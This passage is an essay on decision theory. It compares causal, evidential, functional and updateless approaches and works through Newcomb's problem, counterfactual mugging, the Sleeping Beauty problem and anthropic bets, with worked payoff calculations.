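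The friend's view is a fair check if the contents of the boxes do not depend on the agent's decision in any sense that matters. A believer in logical control thinks they do. She would say the friend sees $100 only because the agent's reasoning leads to Lefty, and that he would see $10 if it led to Righty. Opening the boxes cannot settle whether she or the friend is right.

### An exact copy

The same problem can arise without a predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. They are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each knows that the other reasons the same way from the same considerations.

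According to causal decision theory, the agent should defect, because defecting adds $1,000 to her winnings whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so they each leave with $1,000. An agent who thinks of the twin's reasoning as the very reasoning she is doing now sees only two possible results, $1,000,000 and $1,000, and cooperates. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem again. If we replace "opaque box full" with "twin cooperates", the payoffs in the table stay the same.

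A believer in logical control agrees that nothing passes between the prisoner's room and the copy's. But she claims that one procedure produces both decisions, so they are not two separate decisions that happen to match.

### The special-case argument

From here it is a short way to the view that causal control is only a special case of logical control:

1. A decision is the output of a procedure that starts from an agent's beliefs and goals and arrives at an action.
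2. The agent's body is one place where this output appears. A copy's body is another, and so is an accurate model of the agent in a predictor's head.
3. If the procedure had a different output, the output would be different in all of these places.
4. Further facts depend on each appearance of the output. The movement of the agent's hand decides which boxes she carries away, and the predictor's model decides what is in them.
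5. An agent should therefore judge a possible output by everything that depends on it. The physical effects of her own body's movement are one route by which facts depend on it, and there may be others.

On this view, the farmer who harvests his field has only causal control over his crop because nobody is running his procedure anywhere else. The causal calculation gives the right answer for him, and for most people most of the time. It goes wrong only when copies or good predictors are involved.

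Yudkowsky and Soares developed this view into functional decision theory. An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They call the underlying relation subjunctive dependence, and explain it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and each display depends on the sum. If a scribe in Paris copies down what one of them shows, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, since the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one were green.

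They also write the expected utility of an action in a form that fits all three theories:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here P(a ↪ o) is the weight on outcome o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. The theories differ in how they construct this scenario. An evidential agent conditions on the act, a causal agent changes only the act and its physical effects, and a functional agent changes the output of her decision procedure and everything that depends on that output. The dispute about control is therefore also a dispute about the weights, whether we read them as belief or as concern.

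The smoking lesion problem shows how functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. It has the same structure as the farmer's restlessness under low air pressure. An evidential agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not contain a model of her reasoning and its presence does not depend on what she concludes. Yudkowsky had earlier supported this distinction by arguing that a causal agent, by her own standards, would accept one binding commitment and refuse another. She would gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor makes his prediction, since that would cause him to fill it. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, even before the cancer spreads,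 since that would not improve her health.

The calculator example supports a broad notion of dependence, but it doesn't quite show that causation is a kind of dependence in that sense. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems' behaviours depend on a function when both compute it. The scribe does no arithmetic, so her note fits their notion only because it would have been different if the display had been, and many philosophers already define causal dependence that way. An agent who follows functional decision theory also needs ordinary causal knowledge to connect her procedure's output to the movement of her hand, and that movement to the money. It might be better to say that functional decision theory adds logical dependence to causal dependence than that it derives one from the other.

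### Which theory does better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that functional agents end up richer than causal agents in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists have long replied that the predictor rewards irrational people. We could invent a predictor who pays everyone who picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would conclude that we should choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays them for what he expects them to do, however they decide, so anyone who predictably takes one box can collect the million.

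This makes Newcomb's problem fairer than the alphabet case, but a causal theorist can accept it. She can agree that it pays to be the sort of person who takes one box, and still hold that once the boxes are in front of her, taking the second adds $1,000. In the discussion under *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a commenter objected to comparisons in which an agent can "decide to follow FDT" but a causal agent cannot bind himself. Deciding to follow a theory before the predictor looks has physical effects, so a causal agent would have a causal reason to do it.

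Part of the disagreement comes from the two sides measuring success differently. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on both sides declare one theory better than another without defining good performance. He represents each agent by a set of equations in which every variable depends on its causes, with separate terms for the agent's own model of the situation and for the decision theory she follows. He then scores a theory by imagining that a policy or education programme makes a whole population adopt it. Under certain assumptions, the theory that scores best is a new one he calls personal decision theory, under which agents should maximise their counterfactual utility as they themselves model it.

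The definition adds clarity, but it favours one side's question. If a predictor can tell which theory people follow, teaching everyone a theory changes his predictions as well as their choices, all by ordinary causes. An educator can use a score of this kind to decide what to teach, but someone already standing in front of the boxes cannot use it to determine whether her decision influences them.

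### If the procedure had a different output

The third step of the special-case argument concerns what would follow if a procedure had a different output. But the output of a fixed procedure on a fixed input is mathematically necessary. There is no possible world in which 6288 and 1048 add up to 7337, or in which a procedure that yields "one box" yields "two boxes" on the same input. A causal agent compares possible worlds with different acts, but a functional agent has to compare her world with an impossible one, and no assignment of weights to possible worlds determines what the impossible world would be like. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles, and the common name for the ones an agent needs here is logical counterfactuals.

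Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, conditionals with impossible antecedents, the main drawback of their theory. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also doesn't need a general account. She only has to know how a predictor's forecast would change with her decision, and people manage that reasonably well. But a mathematician who asks what follows if the conjecture is false does not yet know whether it is, so she is reasoning under uncertainty, as an evidential agent does when she conditions on an act. The functional agent also needs a way to tell which facts would change with the output and which would merely be correlated with it. Without that, she cannot justify treating predictors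 and lesions differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject having the agent ask "what if I used a different procedure?" instead, because the predictor has modelled the procedure she actually uses. For his forecast to match her act, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual procedure predicts as if it had behaved differently, and she would be back to asking the original question.

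*Operationalizing FDT* instead draws a "logical causal graph" in which the output of the procedure is one of the variables. An agent can then set that variable and trace the arrows, much as a causal agent does with acts. This gives definite answers once someone has supplied the graph, but the disagreement is over which arrows belong in it. Exact copies are the easy case. It is harder to say how much the other prisoner's decision depends on mine if she reasons almost as I do but rounds one number differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another presentation of functional decision theory, acknowledges that a full version will need a theory of "algorithmic similarity" as well as one of logical counterfactuals.

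An agent might try to avoid all this by proving what would happen. Suppose a program must choose between $5 and $10. It looks for proofs of statements like "if I take this, I get that much", and acts on the first set it finds. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the program doesn't take the $10. A program that found a proof of this statement would take the $5, which would make the statement true.

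Such a proof can exist. The program can reason about itself, and it may be able to verify that if the statement has a proof, the program will take the $5 and the statement will be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Depending on the order in which it searches, the program may therefore take the $5 based on a valid proof. Researchers call these conditionals spurious. One remedy is to make the program take an action as soon as it proves that it will not take that action. A sound proof system then never proves this about any action, and in this example the program gets the $10. The remedy prevents one bad inference, but we still have no general account of what would follow from a different output.

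### Bets on a settled past

Kment rejects both the evidential and the causal theory, and shows that we can sometimes favour taking one box without believing in a second kind of influence. He starts from a case that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised against causal decision theory. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and each option is a bet on the proposition D, that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws determine that she keeps it down.

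| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

She cannot affect the past or the laws, so on the usual causal calculation D has the same weight, p, in both rows. Raising her arm is then worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down 11p − 10, so she should raise it. But if she raises it, D is false and she loses a dollar, whereas if she keeps it down, D is true and she wins one. The case involves no copy or predictor. She can work out the result in advance, and it seems foolish to lose a dollar on purpose.

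McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, traces the difficulty to the standard theory of counterfactuals. If the laws are deterministic, the present could differ only if the laws were violated or the distant past were different. In the usual causal calculation, an agent who considers raising her arm imagines a small violation of the laws and keeps the past fixed, so she can imagine winning a bet that she cannot win.

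In place of this, Kment proposes that an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not causally affect, and judge each option on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. If she is certain that they settle what she will do, this amounts to the evidential calculation. If she is certain that they do not, it amounts to the causal one. In between, the utility of an option A is a weighted average:

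U(A) = d × EV(A) + (1 − d) × CV(A)

Here d is her credence that the unaffected facts settle her choice, given that they leave A possible. EV(A) is the evidential value of A if they do settle it, and CV(A) is its causal value if they do not.

In Newcomb's problem, this makes the values of the options jump oddly. Suppose that before deciding, the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the opaque box being full. If she is certain that the past makes her choice 99.99 per cent likely but does not settle it, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000, so she takes both. If she becomes certain that the past does settle it, taking one box is suddenly worth 990,000 and taking both only 11,000. Kment replies that her relevant credences change just as abruptly. If the past settles her choice, assuming that taking one box is possible implies that she takes it, which makes a full box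 99 per cent likely.

The formula favours one box even if she thinks there is only a small chance that the past settles her choice. Suppose she puts that chance at 1 per cent, and regards each choice as equally likely if the past does settle it. One box is then worth about 502,500 and both about 498,500. Any chance above roughly 0.2 per cent is enough to favour one box. On this theory, anyone who takes both boxes must be almost certain that determinism, or something close enough to it to fix her choice, is false.

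Kment's theory divides the cases differently from how a believer in logical control would. For a convinced determinist, it coincides with the evidential theory, so if she followed it she would normally refrain from smoking in the lesion problem. Whether the link to her act comes from a predictor or a gene makes no difference. The theory concerns which possibilities an agent may sensibly consider and does not require that her decision influence the box, so it is better evidence against the usual causal calculation than for logical control.

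### Predictors who could exist

The most recent defence of the causal answer is *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Neal (2026). Neal thinks that decades of debate have failed to produce agreement because people do not picture the problem concretely. The theories disagree even if the predictor is far from perfect, since the evidential calculation favours one box whenever his probability of being right is above 0.5005. Neal argues that a predictor could exceed this with present technology by using statistical patterns in what he knows about people, perhaps including their age, grades and birthplace. After the predictor fills the boxes, participants can reconsider for as long as they like, and Neal argues that they should take both.

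A functional agent might well agree. If the predictor bases his forecast on her grades, a different conclusion today would not have changed the forecast, because it would not have changed her grades. The connection between her choice and his forecast is then like the match in color between the pink calculators. The connection would be different if he had worked through her reasoning.

Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If functionalism is right, and having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, the simulated participant would be conscious and unable to tell that she was not the real one. Suppose the participant thinks she is equally likely to be either. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real participant's box. If she is the real participant,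 taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so causal decision theory now favours taking one box because of its ordinary physical effects.

This explains the appeal of taking one box without invoking logical control, but it assumes that if the participant is the simulation, who will never spend the money, she still wants the real participant to have it. With the same concern for her twin in the prisoner's dilemma, she would cooperate out of ordinary generosity, because cooperating gives the twin a million dollars at a cost of $1,000. To find a case where only logical control could justify cooperating, we need twins who each care only about their own winnings. Being unsure which twin she is gives such an agent no reason to cooperate, since defecting causes her to gain $1,000 either way. Neal accepts the causal answer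 to the prisoner's dilemma in general and recommends defecting.

### How strong logical control is

In ordinary life, people seldom simulate one another. The commenter whose terminology Nesov had corrected was drafting a post on applying updateless decision theory to daily life. In one example, the commenter argued that if a bully attacks you, you should do as much damage as you can, regardless of the harm to yourself, because it is good for bullies to predict that you are that sort of person. Nesov replied that this would be control within a single world, since you control the bully through his expectation that you will retaliate.

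Dai replied to the commenter nine years later that he did not think updateless decision theory, or some version of it for humans, had this implication. A bully cannot read your source code and is not good at simulating your decisions, so the probability that he expected a fierce response is nearly the same whether you fight back or not. Fighting all out could also have serious consequences, such as arrest, a lawsuit, school or workplace discipline, or further retaliation. Dai added that he sometimes saw overenthusiastic applications of the theory and felt obliged to push back.

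His point is that the costly act is worth performing only when Δ × B is greater than C. Here B is what you gain if the other party expected the act, C is what the act costs you, and Δ is the probability that he expected it given that you perform it, minus the probability that he expected it given that you don't. In Newcomb's problem Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, B is $1,000,000 and C is $1,000, so the condition holds easily. Suppose escaping the bully is worth 100 to you and an all-out fight costs 30. Then Δ would have to exceed 0.3, but it may be closer to 0.02 for a bully who judges people by their size and their friends.

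Even 0.02 could overstate the case for logical control. Dai's probabilities are conditional on what you do, so they also include mere correlation. If hot-tempered people tend to fight back and also look hot-tempered, the bully's forecast will match their behaviour slightly better than chance, though he has not modelled anyone's reasoning. In practice, bullies are deterred mostly by what they have seen or heard of someone doing before, which is causal control.

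### Definition, strength and kind

Either kind of control can be weak or strong, so strength does not distinguish them. One vote in a large election is very unlikely to change the result, while an exact copy of an agent always makes the same choice as the agent. Logical control among people is usually weak because they predict one another badly, and better predictors would make it stronger.

Causal and logical control are separate by definition. To find what an act controls causally, we suppose that the act is different but its causes are the same, and see what else changes. To find what a decision controls logically, we suppose that the decision procedure gives a different output everywhere it runs, and see what else changes. An agent who follows functional decision theory uses both in one calculation, but they still cover different facts. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has logical control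 over the contents of the opaque box if the predictor has modelled her reasoning, but she never has causal control over them.

Causal and acausal control also seem to differ in kind. If someone tampers with one of the two calculators so that it displays 7337, the other will still display 7336. An experiment like this can show whether one thing causally influences another. Nobody can tamper with the sum, so observation can establish at most that two systems compute the same function. No experiment would settle whether an agent should then treat the other system's output as hers to decide, which is why the case of the selfish twins is hard. A good theory of logical counterfactuals might still show that both kinds of control are forms of one broader relation. Until someone has such a theory, the special-case argument gives a reason to count logical dependence when choosing, but not to think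 that it is the same thing as causal influence.

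## What changes when an agent observes something

The farmer cut the weight on a storm from 0.3 to about 0.10 after his barometer held steady. If the weight is a credence, the change is easy to explain because the barometer reading is evidence about which world is real. It is less obvious why the reading should change how much he cares about a world, but a defender of the caring interpretation can answer that it needn't. The farmer can keep his original weights and still choose the same action as he would after conditioning, because his action cannot affect the worlds that conditioning removes.

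### Conditioning with fixed weights

Suppose the farmer chooses a whole policy before he looks at the barometer. Let c(w) be his caring weight on world w, and U(w, π) the utility of that world if he follows policy π. The policy's score, summed over all worlds, is

V(π) = Σ c(w) × U(w, π)

Now assume that the outcome in each world depends only on the action he takes at the observation he makes there. If the barometer holds steady, the crop depends on how he responds to a steady reading, and it makes no difference how he would have responded to a falling one. We can then group the worlds by observation. The worlds that contain an observation o add the following amount to the score, where a is the action the policy assigns to o:

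Σ c(w) × u(w, a), summed over the worlds that contain o

No other part of the policy appears in this sum, so the farmer can find the best action for each observation separately. If he conditioned on o, he would maximise the same sum divided by the total weight of the worlds that contain o. That total is the same for every action, so dividing by it doesn't change which action is best.

The weights from the farmer's original example give these contributions:

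| | Barometer falls | Barometer holds steady |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.38 × 60 = 22.8 | 0.62 × 60 = 37.2 |
| Wait | 0.14 × 80 = 11.2 | 0.56 × 80 = 44.8 |

The best policy is to harvest if the barometer falls and wait if it holds steady. It scores 67.6, while always harvesting scores 60 and always waiting scores 56. Dividing 44.8 by 0.62 gives the expected utility of about 72 that the farmer found by conditioning.

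After the barometer reads steady, a farmer may care as much as ever about the worlds where it falls, but nothing he does now will save or ruin a crop there. On this interpretation, the prior expresses his concern for each world, and conditioning expresses control by excluding the worlds his actions can't affect.

Someone who thinks the weights are credences can use the same algebra, and economists generally do. Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, call dynamic consistency the main justification for Bayesian updating. An agent is dynamically consistent if her preferences after an observation respect the plan she made for it beforehand. They add that if updating means adopting a new probability measure for each event, only the Bayesian measures are dynamically consistent. The derivation therefore doesn't support the caring reading over the belief reading. But it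 does show that a defender of caring weights can explain why we should learn from a barometer without claiming that we stop caring about anything.

It also relies on adding up values across worlds. Suppose the farmer instead ranks policies by their worst outcome. If he plans to harvest on a falling reading, waiting on a steady one lowers the worst outcome from 60 to 0. If he plans to wait on a falling reading, the worst outcome is already 0, and waiting on a steady one doesn't lower it. So he cannot choose his response to one reading without knowing his response to the other.

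### Counterfactual mugging

The other assumption, that each world's outcome depends only on the action taken there, fails in the thought experiment in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest being who can perfectly predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for the $100. You first learn of this after the toss, when Omega explains the arrangement and tells you that the coin landed tails.

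Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But if you condition on tails, the weight on heads falls to zero, so paying just loses $100 and refusing looks better. Conditioning picks the wrong policy because the payment in the heads world depends on what you do when Omega asks you in the tails world. You should therefore still count the heads world after you see tails. If its weight is h, paying is the better policy whenever 10,000h is greater than 100(1 − h), which is true for any h above about 0.0099, so even someone who gives heads only 1 per cent of her concern should pay.

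An updateless agent pays, because she follows the policy that scores best by the weights she held before observing anything. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, but according to the LessWrong Wiki entry *Counterfactual mugging*, both refuse to pay here. An agent who follows either theory normally conditions on what she has seen before she compares her options. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) links Bayesian updating to both dynamic consistency and what economists call consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should affect a choice. In Omega's game, an agent has to give up one of the two. Refusing violates dynamic consistency, because she abandons the plan she would have made before the toss. To keep to that plan, she has to pay for the sake of an outcome that can no longer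 happen, which violates consequentialism.

Nesov ruled out the ordinary reasons for paying. You had no advance warning, so you could not have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused. You will never meet Omega again, so you cannot gain from a reputation for paying. He also stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so no sizeable group of your counterparts collects the $10,000.

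A commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Suppose Omega then told you that you missed out on $10,000 because you would have refused to hand over $100. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss the two results were equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, and that sort of person pays when asked. Another commenter replied that the coin has already landed, and handing over $100 now does not increase the chance of getting $10,000.

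The discussion also produced a more realistic case. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour buys one on your behalf, and it loses. One person thought you owed him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you have causal reasons to pay him, because you have to go on living next to him and may want favours in future. It also wasn't clear that he would have given you the prize only if you were willing to cover the loss. Because of these differences, our sympathy for the neighbour is weak evidence about whether to pay Omega.

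Refusing is harder to defend in a symmetrical version of the game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. The person who refuses can no longer say that payers lose out in the actual world. She can still say that paying $100 there doesn't cause her to get the reward, which depends on what she would have done on the other result. This is the causal theorist's position in Newcomb's problem, and people who found it convincing there will probably find it convincing here.

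*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that you should refuse to pay unless you have had a chance to commit beforehand. An agent who hears about the game before the toss should commit to paying, because the policy is then worth $4,950 to her. An agent who is "born into" the problem has made no commitment, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as if she were still in that earlier position. He writes that the world where the coin landed heads simply doesn't exist. A reply posted under the paper points out that agents who can modify themselves would have reason to become updateless before facing such a problem. Most later agents would then be descended from agents who had done so, and it would be strange if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. This is a good reason to expect updateless agents to become common, but it gives someone who never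 modified herself no reason to pay once the coin has landed.

The caring reading makes paying easier to understand. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post from a few months after Nesov's, asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from once Omega has announced the result. If it is a credence, the agent is choosing by a belief she no longer holds. If it measures how much she cares about the heads world, the announcement gives her no reason to change it. This is presumably why Dai thought caring weights suited updateless choice.

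However, the caring reading does not require anyone to pay. An agent could care only about worlds that, for all she knows, might be her own. When she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would stop caring about the heads world and refuse to pay. If people can have arbitrary values, as Dai claimed, it is hard to see why they could not have these. Before the toss, she would want to prevent this change, so her values are unstable over time, but that instability is not obviously irrational. The argument for paying therefore also needs the premise that the weights she gives to worlds should stay fixed when she observes something.

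Updateless choice also makes an agent's decisions depend on worlds she has already ruled out. A commenter imagined "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Once Omega appears, you know you have not met No-mega. But if you are updateless, you still have to count the worlds where you would have met him, at the weights you gave them before Omega appeared.

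We therefore need to know how far back to look for those weights. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, one answer is that an agent should act as if she had made commitments when she came into existence, or shortly afterwards, even though she could not have thought through every possible commitment then. According to the post, Dai's version also uses the agent's earlier beliefs about logic. If Omega looked up the millionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin, an agent who had since worked out the digit would have to choose as if she still didn't know it.

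Some defenders of updateless choice also doubt that such agents should maximise expected utility. The usual argument for expected utility relies on the independence axiom, which implies that if you prefer keeping $100 to losing it, you should still prefer keeping it when a coin flip could replace either option with the same other prize. In Omega's game you would rather keep the $100, but you would also rather have the policy of paying, because the other prize is $10,000 if your policy is to pay and nothing if it is to refuse. An updateless agent can still use expected utility to rank whole policies, as the calculation above did, but she loses one of the standard reasons for doing so.

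### Sleeping Beauty

The derivation also assumed that an agent makes each observation only once in a world. This assumption fails in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. What credence should she have in heads when she wakes?

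"Halfers" say 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up whatever happened, so she learns nothing new by waking. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if we repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. The general rule behind the halfer answer is the self-sampling assumption, under which an observer reasons as if she were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in her world and belong to a chosen group, called the reference class. Thirders rely on the self-indication assumption, under which she reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers who might exist, which favours worlds with more observers like her.

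In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) tries to settle the matter by asking which bets Beauty should accept. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can take a bet that pays her $2 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. She bets once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, so always accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × 2 × $1 = $0. She is therefore indifferent at odds of two to one, which correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

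Because money can be worth more in some circumstances than in others, Matolcsi also considers a bet whose prize is an experience. At each waking, Beauty chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number generator produces a number below p. The generator draws a new number at each waking. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two.

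If two chocolates are twice as good as one, even when she forgets them both, the coin gives her half a chocolate on average and the generator gives her 0.5p + 0.5 × 2p. These are equal when p is 1/3. But perhaps going through exactly the same pleasure twice, with no memory of the first time, is no better than having it once. Then all that matters is whether she eats chocolate at least once. Betting on the coin gives her a chance of 1/2. Betting on the generator gives her a chance of p if the coin landed heads and 1 − (1 − p)² if it landed tails, so she is indifferent when

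0.5p + 0.5(1 − (1 − p)²) = 0.5

which simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If a second identical chocolate adds something, but less than the first, the answer falls between 0.333 and 0.382. With the second worth half as much, for example, it is about 0.354.

Counting repeated pleasures once doesn't give 1/2 because on tails the generator gives Beauty two separate chances to win. If it used the same number on both days, her chance of eating chocolate would be p whichever way the coin landed, and she would be indifferent at p = 1/2. So her "probability" of heads depends on how she values repeated experiences and even on how the generator works, neither of which is evidence about the coin.

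Matolcsi then considers bets whose prize is a new happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth, and thinks they lead him back to the answer 1/3. But the method fails for questions such as whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. He concludes that in such problems we should stop asking for a probability and ask exactly which bet or action is on offer.

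### Totals, averages and copies

Stuart Armstrong had already developed a similar theory in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). He offers Beauty a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks how much she should be willing to pay for it. He uses the ordinary probability of 1/2 for the coin and never assigns a credence to which waking she is experiencing. His main principle is that Beauty can commit on Sunday to what she will do later, as long as her later selves remember the commitment and share her preferences. The price she should accept then depends on what she wants for the waking Beauties.

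Suppose she adds up their winnings. At a price of x, each of them loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, where there are two of them. The policy of buying is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, just as a thirder would. If she cares about the average winnings of the Beauties in each world, the policy is worth

0.5(1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 0.5 − x

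and she should buy only below £1/2, like a halfer. A Beauty who cares only about some cause outside herself, and will spend all her winnings on it, acts like one who values totals, since on tails the cause gets the money twice.

This also explains why the choice of reference class matters so much under the self-sampling assumption. Suppose an average-valuing Beauty also cares about n other people who are unaffected by the bet. She will pay up to £0.50 for the coupon if n is 0, about £0.57 if n is 1, and about £0.64 if n is 8. This maximum approaches £2/3 as n grows. Including more people in the average has the same effect as enlarging the reference class, and seems equally arbitrary.

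Selfish agents are harder to deal with, because two attitudes that both seem to deserve the name "selfish" lead to different bets. Armstrong considers a variant in which there is no Beauty on Sunday, and the experimenters create one person on heads and two on tails. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose each is equally likely to be the one created on heads. Beauty can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 on tails. If she cares only about Beauty, she loses x in a quarter of cases, neither gains nor loses in the quarter where only Snow White exists, and gains 1 − x in the half where both exist. The coupon is worth 0.5 − 0.75x to her, so she pays up to £2/3. But she might care about anyone psychologically identical to her who exists alone on heads, and regard Snow White as a separate person only when both exist. She then loses x in every heads world, so she pays only up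 to £1/2.

To get these results without a Sunday commitment, Armstrong needs further principles. One is that agents who face identical choices with identical consequences should decide alike, however the situation arose. Another, which he uses for selfish agents, treats two problems as equivalent if the copies' linked decisions lead to the same payoffs. He admits that a causal theorist could object, because this principle lets an agent consider what her copies will do. Anthropic decision theory extends the idea to agents who are not exact copies. An agent who follows the theory accepts a link between her decisions and another agent's if the link will hold when both accept it. She then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. Armstrong regards the theory as a version of updateless choice for problems about copies, and leaves open how agents with different aims should divide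 the gains.

His results show that the odds at which Beauty bets do not reveal her credence. Those odds also depend on whether she takes responsibility for what her other self does. Suppose, as in *A Stranger Priority* (Carlsmith 2022), that Beauty cares equally about both wakings and must risk $10 on tails each time she wakes. How much would she have to win on heads to make the bet worthwhile?

| | Credence of 1/2 in heads | Credence of 1/3 in heads |
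|---|---|---|
| Counts only the bet at this waking | $10 | $20 |
| Also counts the linked bet at the other waking | $20 | $40 |

A causal agent counts only the bet at this waking, while an evidential agent also counts the bet at the other waking, because her choice now is strong evidence of her choice then. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both demand $20 on heads, so their responses to this bet don't distinguish them. An evidential thirder demands $40, as if her credence in heads were only 1/5. On Sunday she would have accepted $20, because she gave heads a probability of 1/2 and expected to lose $10 twice on tails.

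Opponents of updating say that the evidential thirder has counted the second waking twice, once in her credence and again in her stakes. DiGiovanni discusses a case by Paul Christiano that has the same problem without memory loss. A calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true, and you initially thought the statement as likely true as false. Christiano thinks you should clearly bet on it as if its probability were 99 per cent. Suppose the universe contains many copies of you with similar calculators, and you care about all their winnings equally. 99 times as many copies see this report if the statement is true as if it is false. If you first condition on the report and then count the copies who make the same bet, you will accept odds of 99 × 99 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99 per cent.

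The policy calculation avoids this because it starts from the original weights of 1/2 and counts the copies once, which gives odds of 99 to 1. We derived conditioning from a sum over worlds in which each observation occurred once. When an observation occurs many times in a world and the agent chooses for everyone who makes it, the sum already includes the number of observers, so she should not also condition on the observation.

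### Whether credence is more than betting

An agent who does both can end up accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good to her but together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni gives an example from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. In one version, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins her $17 on heads and loses her $14 on tails. At each waking, she is offered another that loses her $19 on heads and wins her $6 on tails. An evidential thirder accepts all of them and loses $2 however the coin lands. On heads, she wins $17 and loses $19. On tails, she loses $14 and wins $6 twice, because she wakes twice.

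DiGiovanni does not think this refutes her. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then when she wakes she thinks tails likely enough to make the second bet worthwhile, and what she would have planned on Sunday is no longer relevant. He also objects to choosing a rule for belief by how well it works with a particular decision theory. A causal thirder turns down the second bet, and so does an evidential thirder who is selfish towards her other self, so choosing the rule this way would make someone's credence in heads depend on whether she is selfish or which decision theory she accepts. DiGiovanni can think of no other subject where our beliefs about the world should depend on our values like this. He treats beliefs as basic, and asks whether someone who had only one decision to make in her life, and so could never fall for a series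 of bets, would have no reason to believe anything.

Carlsmith likewise separates how to bet from what to believe. An evidential halfer can demand $20 because she knows another version of her may be making the same bet, and still expect to see heads when she leaves the room as confidently as she would after any other toss. Carlsmith compares her to someone who knows that a fair coin decided whether her sandwich is poisoned. That person turns down an even bet that pays only if the sandwich is poisoned, because she would be dying and couldn't use the money, but she still thinks the chance of poison is 1/2. Carlsmith also treats whether the universe contains many copies of him as a question about what is true, and he thinks we often need an answer to such questions before we can decide how to bet.

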